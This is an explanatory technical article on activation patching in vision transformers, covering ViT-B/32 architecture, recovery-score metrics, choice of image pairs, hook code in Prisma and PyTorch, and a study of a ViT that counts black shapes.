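# Activation patching across image positions: locating class information in vision transformers

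## What are patch tokens, the CLS token and activation patching?

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into squares, turns each square into a vector, and processes the vectors with a transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on one image and saves some of the vectors it computes. The researcher then runs the network on a second image, replaces the matching vectors with the saved ones, and checks whether the output changes. Each vector has a known position in the sequence and a known depth in the network, so the experiment can help locate the information that determines the output. The output here is a class, which is one label from a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "school bus".

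### One image through a ViT-B/32

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, or ViT. ViT-Base, the smallest of its three sizes, has 12 layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers. The "32" in ViT-B/32 is the side length, in pixels, of each square image patch.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels gives a 7 by 7 grid of such squares, or patches, so 49 in all. Each patch contains 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, which are the red, green and blue values of its pixels. The model multiplies these by a learned matrix, the same for all patches, to get a vector of 768 numbers called a patch token. This vector does not yet record where in the image the patch came from, so the model adds a position embedding, a learned vector that is different for each place in the grid but the same for every image.

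The model then adds one more vector, the CLS token (short for "class"), to the front of the sequence. The model learns this token's starting values during training, and they are the same for every image. The sequence now has 50 positions, 49 for patch tokens and one for the CLS token.

Twelve blocks follow. Each block has an attention step and an MLP step (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, here a small two-layer network), and Dosovitskiy and colleagues write them as

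$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell .$$

Here $z_\ell$ is the table of 50 vectors after block $\ell$, MSA is attention, and LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each vector before the step uses it. The plus signs mean that each step adds an update to the vector at a position instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running sum the position's residual stream. A ViT-B/32 has 50 residual streams, and by the end each is the sum of its starting vector and 24 updates.

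Attention is where the positions meet. Each of the 12 attention heads in a block computes three short vectors from the stream at every position $i$: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, each with 64 numbers. The head then writes to position $i$ a weighted sum of the values at all positions:

$$\sum_{j} A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{64}}\right).$$

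The sum runs over all 50 positions, so information from any of them can enter the stream at $i$. No other operation in the block combines positions. Layer normalisation and the MLP process one vector at a time, so the MLP's update at position 17, for example, depends only on the vector at that position. If information about a goldfish's tail reaches the CLS token, attention carried it there, perhaps through other patch tokens.

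GPT-style language models use a mask that lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. A ViT has no such mask, so a change at one position can spread to all 50 within a single block.

Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, trained a small ViT without attention, the step in which tokens exchange information. The model processed each patch in isolation and averaged the results only at the end. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, it reached 69.2% accuracy, compared with 78.2% for the same model with attention. Individual patches therefore contain much of the information that separates these classes, provided that the model combines the evidence from all of them. Without attention, a model that classified from the CLS token would give every photograph the same label, because that token would receive nothing from the image.

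### From the last block to a class

The readout is the rule that turns the final vectors into class scores. Dosovitskiy and colleagues normalise the final CLS vector and feed it to a classification head, which doesn't use the 49 final patch tokens. During pre-training the head is an MLP with one hidden layer; for the final task they replace it with a single linear layer. With 1,000 classes, that layer computes 1,000 weighted sums of the 768 numbers in the normalised CLS vector, and each sum is the score, or logit, of one class.

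A second readout drops the CLS token and averages the patch tokens instead. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues first tried this, it performed very badly, and they traced the failure to the learning rate. With a suitable rate, the two readouts worked about equally well, so the field could have done without the CLS token, a convention it inherited from text models. A third readout gives the classifier the CLS vector joined to the average of the patch tokens.

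The readout determines which of the final layer's 50 outputs can affect the prediction. With a CLS readout, only the CLS token's output can. If the model instead averages the patch tokens, each contributes 1/49 of the vector that the head receives, so no single one is likely to determine the predicted class.

Training also treats the two kinds of token differently. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, note that most pre-training methods apply their loss (the quantity that training reduces) only to the CLS token, while some apply it only to patch tokens and others, including DINOv2, use a separate loss for each. Yet both kinds pass through the same weights. When Marouani and colleagues compared CLS and patch vectors in several trained models, they found that the normalisation before attention lowers the similarity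 between them to around zero or below, and that attention raises it again. The two kinds also share fewer of their largest dimensions in deeper blocks. CLS and patch vectors therefore have the same length but largely different formats, which is a good reason for experiments to move a vector only into the same position in another run, and never, for example, from a patch position into CLS.

### Replacing one vector with another

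An activation is any value that a network computes on the way from input to output. The relevant activations here are the vectors $h^l_i$, each of which is the residual stream at position $i$ after block $l$.

Take two photographs, one of a goldfish in a bowl and one of the same bowl without the fish. The experiment needs three forward passes, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, lay out for language models. The source run processes the goldfish image, and the researcher saves its activations. An ordinary run on the empty bowl supplies the scores for comparison. The third pass starts from the empty bowl again, but after block $l$ the researcher overwrites the vector at position $i$ with the one from the source run, and the remaining blocks compute as usual on whatever they now receive. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, who ran such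 experiments on a ViT-B/32, write the replacement as

$$\tilde{h}^{\,l}_t = h^l_t \ \text{ with } \ h^l_{t,i} \leftarrow h^l_{s,i},$$

where $s$ is the source run and $t$ the target run, the one that receives the foreign vector. The index $i$ can also stand for a group of positions, such as the patches that cover the fish, or all 49.

If the goldfish score rises towards its value in the source run, the vector at that position and depth carried something that differs between the two images and that the later blocks use. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the output typically falls between those of the two unaltered runs.

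The architecture alone determines the results of some patches. Replacing all 50 vectors after any block must reproduce the source output exactly, because the later blocks have no other input. If it doesn't, the code has a bug. Replacing the CLS token before the first block must change nothing, because it is the same vector in both runs.

Replacing a patch token deep in the network changes more than the information about its original square, because the vector also contains everything that attention has added since. After eight blocks, the vector at the top left corner may hold information about a fish in the middle of the picture. Experiments are needed to find out what the vector at a given position contains at a given depth.

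Ablation is a close relative with a cruder aim. It replaces an activation in order to remove the information there, and the replacement can be zero, the average over many images, or the value from some other image:

$$h^l_i \leftarrow 0 \qquad \text{or} \qquad h^l_i \leftarrow \text{mean of } h^l_i \text{ over a dataset} \qquad \text{or} \qquad h^l_i \leftarrow h^l_{s,i}.$$

Ablating an activation by replacing it with its value from another image is the same operation as activation patching, used for a different purpose. Heimersheim and Nanda list "resample ablation", "causal tracing" and "interchange intervention" among the many names for activation patching. They consider replacing an activation with its average slightly better justified than replacing it with zero, because there is no reason to treat zero as a neutral value.

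Their main argument for using a matched source is that it controls what changes. The activations for the prompt "The Colosseum is in" encode that the sentence is in English, that it is about a place, and that the place is the Colosseum. Setting an activation to zero can disturb the output by removing any of this information. Overwriting it with the activation from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark. Similarly, both photographs of the bowl contain the glass, the table and the light from the window, so replacing an activation from one with the activation from the other largely preserves information about them, while a vector of zeros removes it along with the information about the fish.

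That control also means the experiment detects only what differs between the two images, so a poorly chosen pair can miss the information of interest or mix it with something else. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that how the input is corrupted and which score is used can both change the result.

### Reading activations without changing them

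Lincroft and colleagues divide the field's techniques into observational ones, which read a model's internal state, and interventional ones, which alter it and measure the effect. Activation patching and ablation are interventional. Studies of vision transformers often use two observational techniques alongside them.

To use a linear probe, a researcher leaves the model unchanged, collects the vectors at some position and depth for many labelled images, and trains a linear classifier to predict the label from the vector. If the classifier does well on images it has not seen, a weighted sum of the vector's numbers is enough to recover the class. This does not show that the model ever computes or uses that sum. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) object that a probe gives only a correlation, because the information may be present by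 coincidence, and that it is hard to separate what the probe learned from what the model learned.

The other technique needs no training. A researcher takes the vector at any position after any block and feeds it to the model's final normalisation and class head, as if it were the final CLS vector. In language models this is called the logit lens. In a ViT it produces a set of class scores for every patch at every depth. Lincroft and colleagues warn that a later layer may overwrite whatever ranks first in the middle of the network, and that information the output depends on may never appear near the top of the ranking. In a ViT with a CLS readout, the head was also trained on CLS vectors from after the last block. A patch token after block 5 could hold the class in a form the head does not respond to, so a low score there is only weak evidence that the class information is missing.

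Both techniques show what an observer can read from an activation. Huang and Chang found that the model may use information at a different depth from where a probe can read it, so activation patching is worth the extra work.

### Where the method came from

The idea behind activation patching comes from causal mediation analysis, which predates the transformer. In 2001 the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the example of a drug that treats a disease but also causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. Causal mediation analysis separates the part of the drug's total effect that runs through the aspirin, the mediator, from the part that does not.

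In Vig and colleagues' work, the inner components of a language model play the role of the aspirin. After "The nurse said that", their example model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was about 13. They then kept "nurse" in the prompt and set one component at a time, a neuron or an attention head, to the value it takes for "man". The resulting change in the ratio is the indirect effect through that component. This operation is activation patching, though they did not call it that. A researcher can run the same sentence through a model with and without the change, whereas a doctor cannot observe the same patient both with and without a drug. In the smallest standard version of GPT-2, changing 10 attention heads was enough to match the effect of changing all 144.

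In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues used the method to map the effects of individual positions and layers, and called this causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added random noise to the vectors of the subject's name so that the model tended to stop answering "Seattle", and then restored the clean vector at one token and one layer. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the subject, in layer 15, raised it by 8.7 points on average.

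The map also had a second strong region, at the last token of the prompt in the last layers. Meng and colleagues called this region unsurprising because the model makes its prediction from that token. A ViT likewise makes its prediction from the CLS token, so that token has to matter late in the network, and we learn little by confirming it. Patching can still show at what depth the CLS token starts to matter and which positions matter before then.

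A year later, Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapted causal tracing to BLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures. They added noise to all 577 vectors that represent the image, then restored single vectors in the two later parts of the model, which process the question and produce the answer. On 200 questions about colour, the restorations helped mainly in the last layer of the question encoder and the last three layers of the answer decoder. These results show at which layers image information starts to affect the answer, but not where in the image that information is, because Palit and colleagues never restored a vector at an image position.

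Later work suggests that the image positions were the right ones to patch. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) examines models given a picture and a text that contradict each other. Patching only the last token, as is common with language models, left 90 to 98% of outputs unchanged. Patching the text tokens flipped at most 2%. In the study's three larger models, patching the image tokens alone reproduced the full effect.

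A plain image classifier is simpler to study because it has no text and, in the ViT-B/32, only 50 positions and 12 blocks. When the class is read out from the CLS token, the decision depends entirely on the 49 patch tokens before the first block, because CLS does not yet hold any information about the image. After the last block, the decision depends entirely on CLS. The architecture does not determine which positions matter at the depths in between, including whether the shift to CLS happens early or late, suddenly or gradually, and whether patches on the object carry more class information than patches on the background.

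## How is a map of layers and positions built, scored and run?

A single swap measures the effect of one position at one depth. To find out where and when the decision passes from the patch tokens to CLS, a researcher repeats the swap at every position and depth and enters the results in a grid, with one row per depth and one column per position. Lincroft and colleagues describe sweeps of this kind, over many pairs of inputs, as normal research practice. For the goldfish bowl, the procedure goes like this:

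1. Choose two images, here the bowl with the goldfish (clean) and the empty bowl (corrupted), and two classes to compare, say "goldfish" and "soup bowl".
2. Run the model on the clean image and save the vector at every position after every block.
3. Run the model on the corrupted image and record the class scores.
4. Run it on the corrupted image again, but overwrite the vector at one position after one block with the saved one.
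5. Turn the new class scores into a single number and enter it in the grid.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every other position and block, then start again with another pair of images.

The steps are easy to program, but choosing the score, direction and images takes more care because each affects what the map shows.

### From class scores to a recovery score

Suppose that on the clean image the goldfish logit exceeds the soup-bowl logit by 4, and that on the corrupted image it falls short by 3. The logit differences are then +4 and −3. After one vector has been swapped, the difference is +2.6. With these invented numbers, the recovery score is

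$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{2.6 - (-3)}{4 - (-3)} = \frac{5.6}{7} = 0.8 .$$

The swap closed 80% of the gap between the two images. Zhang and Nanda normalise the logit difference this way in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, so that 0 is the score of the corrupted run and 1 is the score of the clean one. Scores can fall outside that range, and a negative score means the clean vector pushed the answer further from "goldfish".

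The formula becomes unstable when the two images give nearly the same logit difference. If the clean run gives +0.4 and the corrupted run +0.3, a swap that raises the logit difference by 0.2 scores 2, and one such pair can distort the average over many pairs. Researchers can leave these pairs out, or sum the numerators and denominators separately over all pairs before dividing.

Subtracting one class's logit from another's cancels anything that raises both equally, such as evidence for a round glass object. The classification head is also linear, so apart from the final normalisation, each update to the vector it receives shifts the logit difference by an amount that doesn't depend on the other updates. The effect of the same shift on a probability depends on the starting point. If only two classes matter, raising the logit difference from −1 to +1 lifts the probability of "goldfish" from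 27% to 73%, while raising it from +4 to +6 lifts it from 98.2% to 99.8%.

Probability can make a gradual change across depth look abrupt on the map. In the example above, the swap that scored 0.8 by logit difference scores 0.95 by probability, and a swap that scored 0.1 would score 0.05. Accuracy exaggerates the change even more. The predicted class flips when the logit difference crosses zero, at a recovery of 3/7 (about 0.43), so accuracy counts any swap below that point as a complete failure and any swap above it as a complete success.

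Zhang and Nanda found that the metric also changes which positions stand out. They patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, which they corrupted by replacing the subject with another. The total effect at the last token of the subject's name was 4.33 times the total effect at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. Probability can also hide components that reduce the model's preference for the right answer. If the corrupted run already gives that answer a probability of 3%, no swap can lower it by more than 3 percentage points.

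The logit difference can also mislead, because it rises when a patch only lowers the wrong class's logit. Suppose the corrupted run gives "goldfish" a logit of 3 and "soup bowl" a logit of 6. A patch that leaves the goldfish logit at 3 and lowers the soup-bowl logit to 0.4 produces a difference of +2.6 and a recovery of 0.8. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that any patch that generally damages the model can have this effect, because the corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high logit. They advise checking the separate logits, but they still trust the logit difference most when metrics disagree.

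### The number of passes, and a shortcut

A full map for ViT-B/32 takes 12 × 50 = 600 patched passes per pair of images, plus one ordinary pass for each image. ViT-B/16 uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 196 patch tokens and a CLS token, so its map takes 12 × 197 = 2,364 patched passes per pair. A thousand pairs need 600,000 patched passes for ViT-B/32 and almost 2.4 million for ViT-B/16.

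The patched run is identical to the ordinary run on the corrupted image up to the swap, so it can resume from a state saved at that depth. This removes about half the computation on average. Swaps at different positions after the same block can also run together as one batch.

Attribution patching is a much faster approximation, which Heimersheim and Nanda mention as a way to speed up sweeps of large models. It uses the gradient of the logit difference $m$ with respect to each vector, that is, the rate at which $m$ changes as each of the vector's 768 numbers changes. If the model responded to changes in a straight line, the effect of a swap would follow from multiplication alone:

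$$m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}} \approx \left(h^l_{s,i} - h^l_{t,i}\right) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial h^l_i} ,$$

with the gradient taken in the corrupted run. One forward pass on each image supplies the two sets of vectors, and a single backward pass supplies the gradients for all positions and depths. Three passes therefore replace 600.

The approximation works best for small changes, and replacing a whole residual stream is a large one. In GPT-2 small, attribution patching tracks real patching well for the outputs of single attention heads but poorly for entire residual streams. In the goldfish example, CLS may attend very little to a square of plain water in the corrupted run, so the gradient through that attention weight is close to zero and the formula predicts almost no effect. A real swap puts a fish in that square, which may sharply raise the attention weight and,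 with it, the class score. Attribution patching can narrow a search to promising cells, but the numbers in the final map should come from real swaps.

### Restoring clean vectors or inserting corrupted ones

The six steps restore clean vectors in a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. A researcher can also do the reverse, which they call noising, and insert corrupted vectors into a clean run to see which swaps break the answer. Denoising tests whether a vector is sufficient to restore the clean answer, while noising tests whether it is necessary to keep that answer. The same formula works for both, but in noising a score of 1 means that the swap did no harm.

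Restoring clean vectors and inserting corrupted ones can give opposite results. For example, a clean image might show two goldfish at opposite ends of a bowl, with neither in the corrupted image, and the model might need only one fish to give the right answer. Copying either fish's clean patch tokens into the corrupted run restores the answer. Replacing one fish's tokens in the clean run with corrupted ones changes nothing, because the other fish is still there. A researcher who ran only the second test, one fish at a time, would conclude that neither fish matters. This redundancy is probably common, because an object in a photograph usually covers several patches, and any of them may be enough to identify it.

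In other cases, restoring misses positions that matter. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the combination. If the corrupted prompt consists of two random words, restoring the input vector of either word alone doesn't bring back the completion, because the other word is still wrong. Inserting a wrong vector for either word into the clean run does break the completion. A ViT that needed to see both a turtle's shell and its head, in different squares, would behave the same way.

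Inserting corrupted vectors can also make a component seem less important than it is, because later components compensate for the damage. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a language-model study in which this compensation replaced about 70% of the lost effect.

When an experiment swaps whole residual streams at one depth, restoring clean vectors at any group of positions in the corrupted run is the same experiment as inserting corrupted vectors at all other positions in the clean run. For example, suppose that after block 6, CLS comes from the corrupted run and all 49 patch tokens come from the clean run. A researcher can create this state by restoring the patch tokens in the corrupted run or by inserting the corrupted CLS token into the clean run. Either way, the last six blocks receive the same 50 vectors and compute the same output.

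For a study of CLS and patch tokens, two restoration curves therefore contain all the information from both patching directions. If restoring only CLS recovers 0.2 at some depth and restoring only the patch tokens recovers 0.3, the model needs clean vectors in both groups. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.8, either group alone is nearly sufficient.

A high score for CLS after block 8 does not show that block 8 did anything important, because the restored vector includes everything that earlier blocks added to it. A large difference between the scores after blocks 7 and 8 would be better evidence that it did.

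### What the pair of images makes visible

Since patching detects only what differs between the two images, the choice of corrupted image decides what the map is about.

| Corrupted image | What the map traces | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Object removed and the gap filled in (inpainting) | Presence of the object | The corrupted image may have no obvious class to compare with |
| Object replaced by another of similar size | Which of the two objects it is | Features that both objects share drop out |
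| Greyscale copy | Colour | Shape is the same in both runs |
| Noise over the object's squares | Whatever the model can recognise in those squares | The result depends on the strength of the noise |
| Blank image | Everything in the picture | Object, background and brightness all change together |

When one image is made by removing or replacing an object in the other, squares outside the edited area have the same pixels in both. Their patch tokens are therefore identical before the first block, and swapping them there must score exactly 0. Any effect at those positions in deeper rows comes from information that attention has moved. This only works if the edit leaves the other pixels unchanged. Saving the edited photograph as a JPEG, for example, can slightly change pixels across the whole picture.

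Noise is easier to apply because it requires no image editing, but experiments on language models give reasons for caution. Zhang and Nanda compared it with exchanging key words for similar ones. In prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", certain heads late in GPT-2 small attend most to "Mary" and copy it to the output. On clean prompts, these heads gave the right name an average of 0.58 of their attention. When the names were exchanged in the corrupted prompt, the heads worked as before with the roles reversed. When noise was added instead, they divided their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. The noise disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information, which puts the model in a state that may never have occurred in training. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, noise also produced peaks two to five times as high as word exchange did.

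Changing different words in the same sentence revealed different parts of the model. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three heads that copy the right name when they changed the second "John", but almost every variant of the method found all three when they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead.

*Activation Patching in Vision Transformers*, a student project at MIT, studied a 12-layer ViT trained to sort CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into ten classes. The model often failed on greyscale copies, and it classified one grey deer as a cat. For 1,000 images, the students ran the colour version as the clean image and the grey version as the corrupted one, restored clean activations layer by layer, and measured the change in the probability of the right class. On average, the effect was largest at layer 4 and in the final layers, though for one photograph of a car layer 6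 mattered more than layer 4.

These layers matter for colour. A deer's outline is the same in both versions of the photograph, so any computation that depends only on the outline is the same in both runs. Restoring it would score 0 even if the model relied on it heavily. The experiment therefore can't locate class information in general. The students recognised this and suggested using blurred images to study edges, and silhouettes to study texture.

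### One position, a group or several layers

The students restored all positions together because a given position may show a deer's leg in one photograph and grass in the next, and averaging the map over images, position by position, would mix the two. Their approach avoids this real problem for vision, but it also loses all information about position. A researcher can instead sort each image's positions into groups, such as object, background and CLS, and average the scores by group. This requires a mask that marks the object's squares.

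The effect of swapping a group of tokens isn't the sum of the effects of swapping each one. Nine patch tokens that each recover 0.02 could together recover 0.9 if the prediction depends on several parts of the object at once, or far less than 0.18 if they interfere. Larger groups are also more likely to have an effect because they contain more vectors, so it makes sense to compare the object's nine patches with nine patches from the background.

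Restoring all positions at once is informative only when the patch replaces less than the full residual stream, because replacing the full stream after any layer reproduces the clean output. The student project defines the state it replaced as the tokens' values after a layer, which taken literally means the full stream. But the effects differed between layers, so the students probably replaced the attention outputs before the model added them to the residual stream. Patching attention outputs measures what one attention step contributes, while patching the residual stream measures everything accumulated there so far.

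Single layers had no distinctive effect in the project, so the students restored three neighbouring layers at a time. The peak at layer 4 in the greyscale study is therefore a joint effect of layers 3 to 5. Zhang and Nanda compared the effects of such windows with the sum of the separate single-layer effects. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL, windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sums. They suspect that restoring a window stops corrupted information from re-entering between the restored layers, or that the layers achieve together what none of them can do alone. They recommend starting with single layers and using windows only if the individual effects are small.

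### Values that the architecture fixes

Some cells of the map have values that are known before the experiment. For a 12-block ViT with a CLS readout, let $R_{\text{CLS}}(l)$ be the recovery from restoring only the CLS token after block $l$, and let $R_{\text{patch}}(l)$ be the recovery from restoring all patch tokens together, where $l = 0$ is the input to the first block.

Before the first block, only the patch tokens differ between the two runs, and after the last block, the head receives only CLS. Four scores follow:

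$$R_{\text{CLS}}(0) = 0, \quad R_{\text{CLS}}(12) = 1, \qquad R_{\text{patch}}(0) = 1, \quad R_{\text{patch}}(12) = 0 .$$

Every ViT with this readout must therefore show a handover from the patch tokens to CLS, even an untrained one, as long as its outputs for the two images differ. Only the depth and shape of the handover are findings, and the curves don't have to rise or fall steadily.

The row after the last block contains no information about the trained model, because CLS always scores 1 and each patch token 0. Swapping at the input to each block, from $l = 0$ to $l = 11$, is more useful. It also takes 600 passes, but it replaces that row with one that shows which squares matter at the start.

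A different readout changes the fixed values:

| Readout | CLS at input | CLS after last block | All patch tokens at input | All patch tokens after last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average of patch tokens | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| CLS joined to the average | 0 | x | 1 | 1 − x |

If the model classifies from the average of the patch tokens, class information doesn't have to move to the CLS token. A CLS token that is present but not used by the head scores 0 at both ends of the network, though it can score above 0 in between if patch tokens pick up information from it. If there is no CLS token, restoring every patch token restores everything, so the score is 1 at every depth.

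When the head reads the average of the patch positions, the 49 single-position scores after the last block add up to exactly 1, or about 0.02 each on average, provided that the head is linear and any final normalisation comes before the averaging. Individual scores can differ widely and some can be negative, so the last row is now informative. If the head receives CLS joined to the average, the scores of the two groups add up to 1 under the same conditions, and the share x depends on the trained weights and the pair of images.

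These differences make it risky to compare maps from models with different readouts, because a late rise in CLS must occur with one readout and cannot occur with the other.

### Running the experiment in Prisma

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) describe Prisma, an open-source library that is the main software for this work on vision models. Its central class, HookedViT, provides a common interface to more than 75 pretrained image and video transformers from the timm, OpenCLIP and Hugging Face collections. Prisma saves activations during a pass and lets researchers change them. It also includes ViTs with one to four layers, which are convenient for testing code, although the best of them classifies only 33% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

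Joseph and colleagues kept the naming conventions and interfaces of TransformerLens, a library for language models. *The Hook System*, a page of the TransformerLens documentation, describes a hook point as a named place in the model that normally passes its input on unchanged. The user can attach a function there that receives the activation and can return a replacement. `run_with_cache` runs the model and saves the activations, and `run_with_hooks` attaches functions for a single pass and then removes them.

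With a classifier already loaded as `model`, two preprocessed images and the index numbers of the two classes, the whole map takes about twenty lines:

```python
torch.set_grad_enabled(False)
model.eval()

clean_logits, clean_cache = model.run_with_cache(clean_image)
corrupted_logits = model(corrupted_image)

def diff(logits):
    return (logits[0, goldfish] - logits[0, soup_bowl]).item()

clean, corrupted = diff(clean_logits), diff(corrupted_logits)
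grid = torch.zeros(12, 50)

for layer in range(12):
    name = f"blocks.{layer}.hook_resid_post"
    for pos in range(50):                 # position 0 is CLS
        def swap(resid, hook):
            resid[:, pos, :] = clean_cache[name][:, pos, :]
            return resid
        logits = model.run_with_hooks(
            corrupted_image, fwd_hooks=[(name, swap)])
        grid[layer, pos] = (diff(logits) - corrupted) / (clean - corrupted)
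```

`hook_resid_post` refers to the residual streams after a block, and `hook_resid_pre` to those before it. The code counts blocks from zero, so `blocks.5` is the sixth block. For one image in a ViT-B/32, the saved residual streams contain 12 × 50 × 768 numbers, or about 1.8 megabytes. By default the cache also holds many other activations, but the `names_filter` option restricts it to the ones the experiment needs.

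Two details can confuse newcomers. First, many of the supported models are versions of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions and may output an embedding, a vector that describes the image, instead of class scores. A researcher can then compare the embedding with those of two captions, such as "a photo of a goldfish" and "a photo of a soup bowl", and use the difference in similarity. Second, TransformerLens now defaults to newer hook names, under which the same hook point is `blocks.5.hook_out`. It keeps the older names as an option, and the models that Joseph and colleagues published with Prisma use those older names.

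TransformerLens has been adding support for vision models. Version 3.0 wraps the original Hugging Face models instead of reimplementing them, and supports 48 architectures. One is LLaVA, which answers questions about images. TransformerLens also has a component for the CLIP image encoder inside such models.

A researcher can also do without either library, because their hooks rely on a standard function of PyTorch, the framework in which these models run. An answer on the PyTorch forum, *Issue with Registering Forward Hooks in a Transformer*, attaches a hook to the last attention step of a ViT-B/32 and obtains an output of shape 1 × 50 × 768: one image, 50 positions and 768 numbers for each. To swap residual streams, the hook goes on the whole block instead:

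```python
block = model.encoder.layers.encoder_layer_5
saved = {}

def save(module, args, output):
    saved["h"] = output.detach().clone()

def swap(module, args, output):
    output = output.clone()
    output[:, pos, :] = saved["h"][:, pos, :]
    return output

handle = block.register_forward_hook(save)
model(clean_image)
handle.remove()

handle = block.register_forward_hook(swap)
patched_logits = model(corrupted_image)
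handle.remove()
```

This version works for models that Prisma does not support, but the user has to find the right module in each model and remove every hook by hand. Hooks can also be left in place by mistake in TransformerLens. The tutorial *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines* attaches its patch with `add_hook`, which keeps the function active until someone removes it. If the hooks were not removed in a loop over 600 cells, each pass would include all the earlier swaps as well as the new one, and the map would show recovery rising steadily only because the swaps had accumulated.

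### Checking the code against known answers

Replacing a state with itself is a useful check before the full sweep. The researcher saves the vectors from the corrupted run and writes them back at the same positions and depths in another run on the corrupted image. Every recovery score must be 0, apart from rounding errors. If the output changes by more than that, the code is saving the activation at one place and inserting it at another, or altering it along the way.

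Such mismatches are easy to introduce. *aloe vit base*, the documentation of a ViT on Hugging Face, warns that recent versions of the Transformers library return the last hidden state of the official ViT and DINOv3 models after the final normalisation, while the documented model returns it before. If someone saved the normalised state and wrote it back into the last block's output, the model would normalise it twice. Patching between two runs on the same image would expose the error, because the class scores would change when they should stay the same.

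This check can't catch a wrong position number, because replacing any vector with itself has no effect. Scores fixed by the architecture can catch it. With a CLS readout, restoring position 0 must score 0 at the input and 1 after the last block, while restoring position 17 after the last block must score 0. If the scores are reversed, the code has probably mixed up CLS with a patch token. For an image pair with a local edit, the input row must also be 0 at every square outside the edit.

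## What happens when object and CLS activations are swapped in a counting model?

Huang and Chang trained a ViT-B/32 to count black shapes and used activation patching to find where the count is encoded at each depth. At the input, no single image patch contains the count, because a black square looks the same whether it is alone or one of ten.

### A model that counts black shapes

Each picture contains between one and ten objects, which are either squares that fill one patch or rectangles that fill three. Huang and Chang aligned the objects with the 7 by 7 grid, so every patch is either completely black or empty, and removing an object leaves all other patches unchanged. The model can't find the answer by counting black patches, because a rectangle covers three patches but counts as one object.

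Huang and Chang made 100 images for each count and used 750 of the 1,000 for training and 250 for testing. They started with a photograph classifier from *How to train your ViT?* (Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021). Steiner and colleagues kept the original ViT design but removed the hidden layer in the head, so the readout is a single linear layer on CLS. Huang and Chang gave the model a head with ten outputs, one per count, and trained it for 250 passes through the training images. After 225 passes it counted every training and test image correctly, so a wrong count in a patched run comes from the swap.

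### Six swaps

In the main example, the clean image contains a square, A, and a rectangle, B. The corrupted image contains only A. The model answers 2 for the clean image and 1 for the corrupted one. Huang and Chang swapped the activations of one object or the CLS token, one layer at a time, and recorded the logit for "two" minus the logit for "one".

"Activation patching across image positions" first copies B's patch tokens from the clean run into the corrupted run, where those squares are empty. This should add an object, and it raised the answer from 1 to 2, but only in early layers. The reverse swap copies the empty squares from the corrupted run over B in the clean run. This should erase B, and the answer fell from 2 to 1, again only in early layers. Both swaps have to work before the first block, so the finding is that they stop working after the early layers.

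Next they swapped A, which is present in both images. In the middle layers, copying A's token from the two-object run into the one-object run raised the answer from 1 to 2, even though it replaced a square with the same square. Copying it the other way in those layers lowered the answer from 2 to 1, even though both shapes were still there.

These two results are the most informative in the study. When A's token came from the one-object run, the model counted one object even though B's tokens were untouched. A's patch has the same pixels in both images, so by the middle layers attention must have added information that depends on B to A's token, and later blocks use it.

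The last two swaps moved the CLS token, once in each direction. If CLS holds the count, the answer should follow the run that the token came from. It did in both directions, but only in the final layers. Because the model reads its answer from CLS, this had to happen by the end of the network, but the count could have reached CLS much earlier than it did.

### Pictures with three and four objects

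The effect at A could occur because A's token carries the source image's count, or because it only pushes the answer up or down a little. The pair with one and two objects can't distinguish these explanations, since both would turn a 1 into a 2. Huang and Chang also tried images with more objects, where the two explanations predict different answers. They number the layers from 0, so layer 6 is the seventh block.

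| Clean image | Corrupted image | Copied from the clean run | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle and two squares (3) | Rectangle only (1) | Rectangle | 2 at layers 7–8, never 3 |
| Rectangle and two squares (3) | Rectangle only (1) | Rectangle and one square | 2 at most |
| Rectangle and two squares (3) | Two squares (2) | Both squares | 3 at layers 6–9 |
| Rectangle and three squares (4) | Rectangle only (1) | Rectangle | 2 at layers 6–8, 1 at layers 9–11 |
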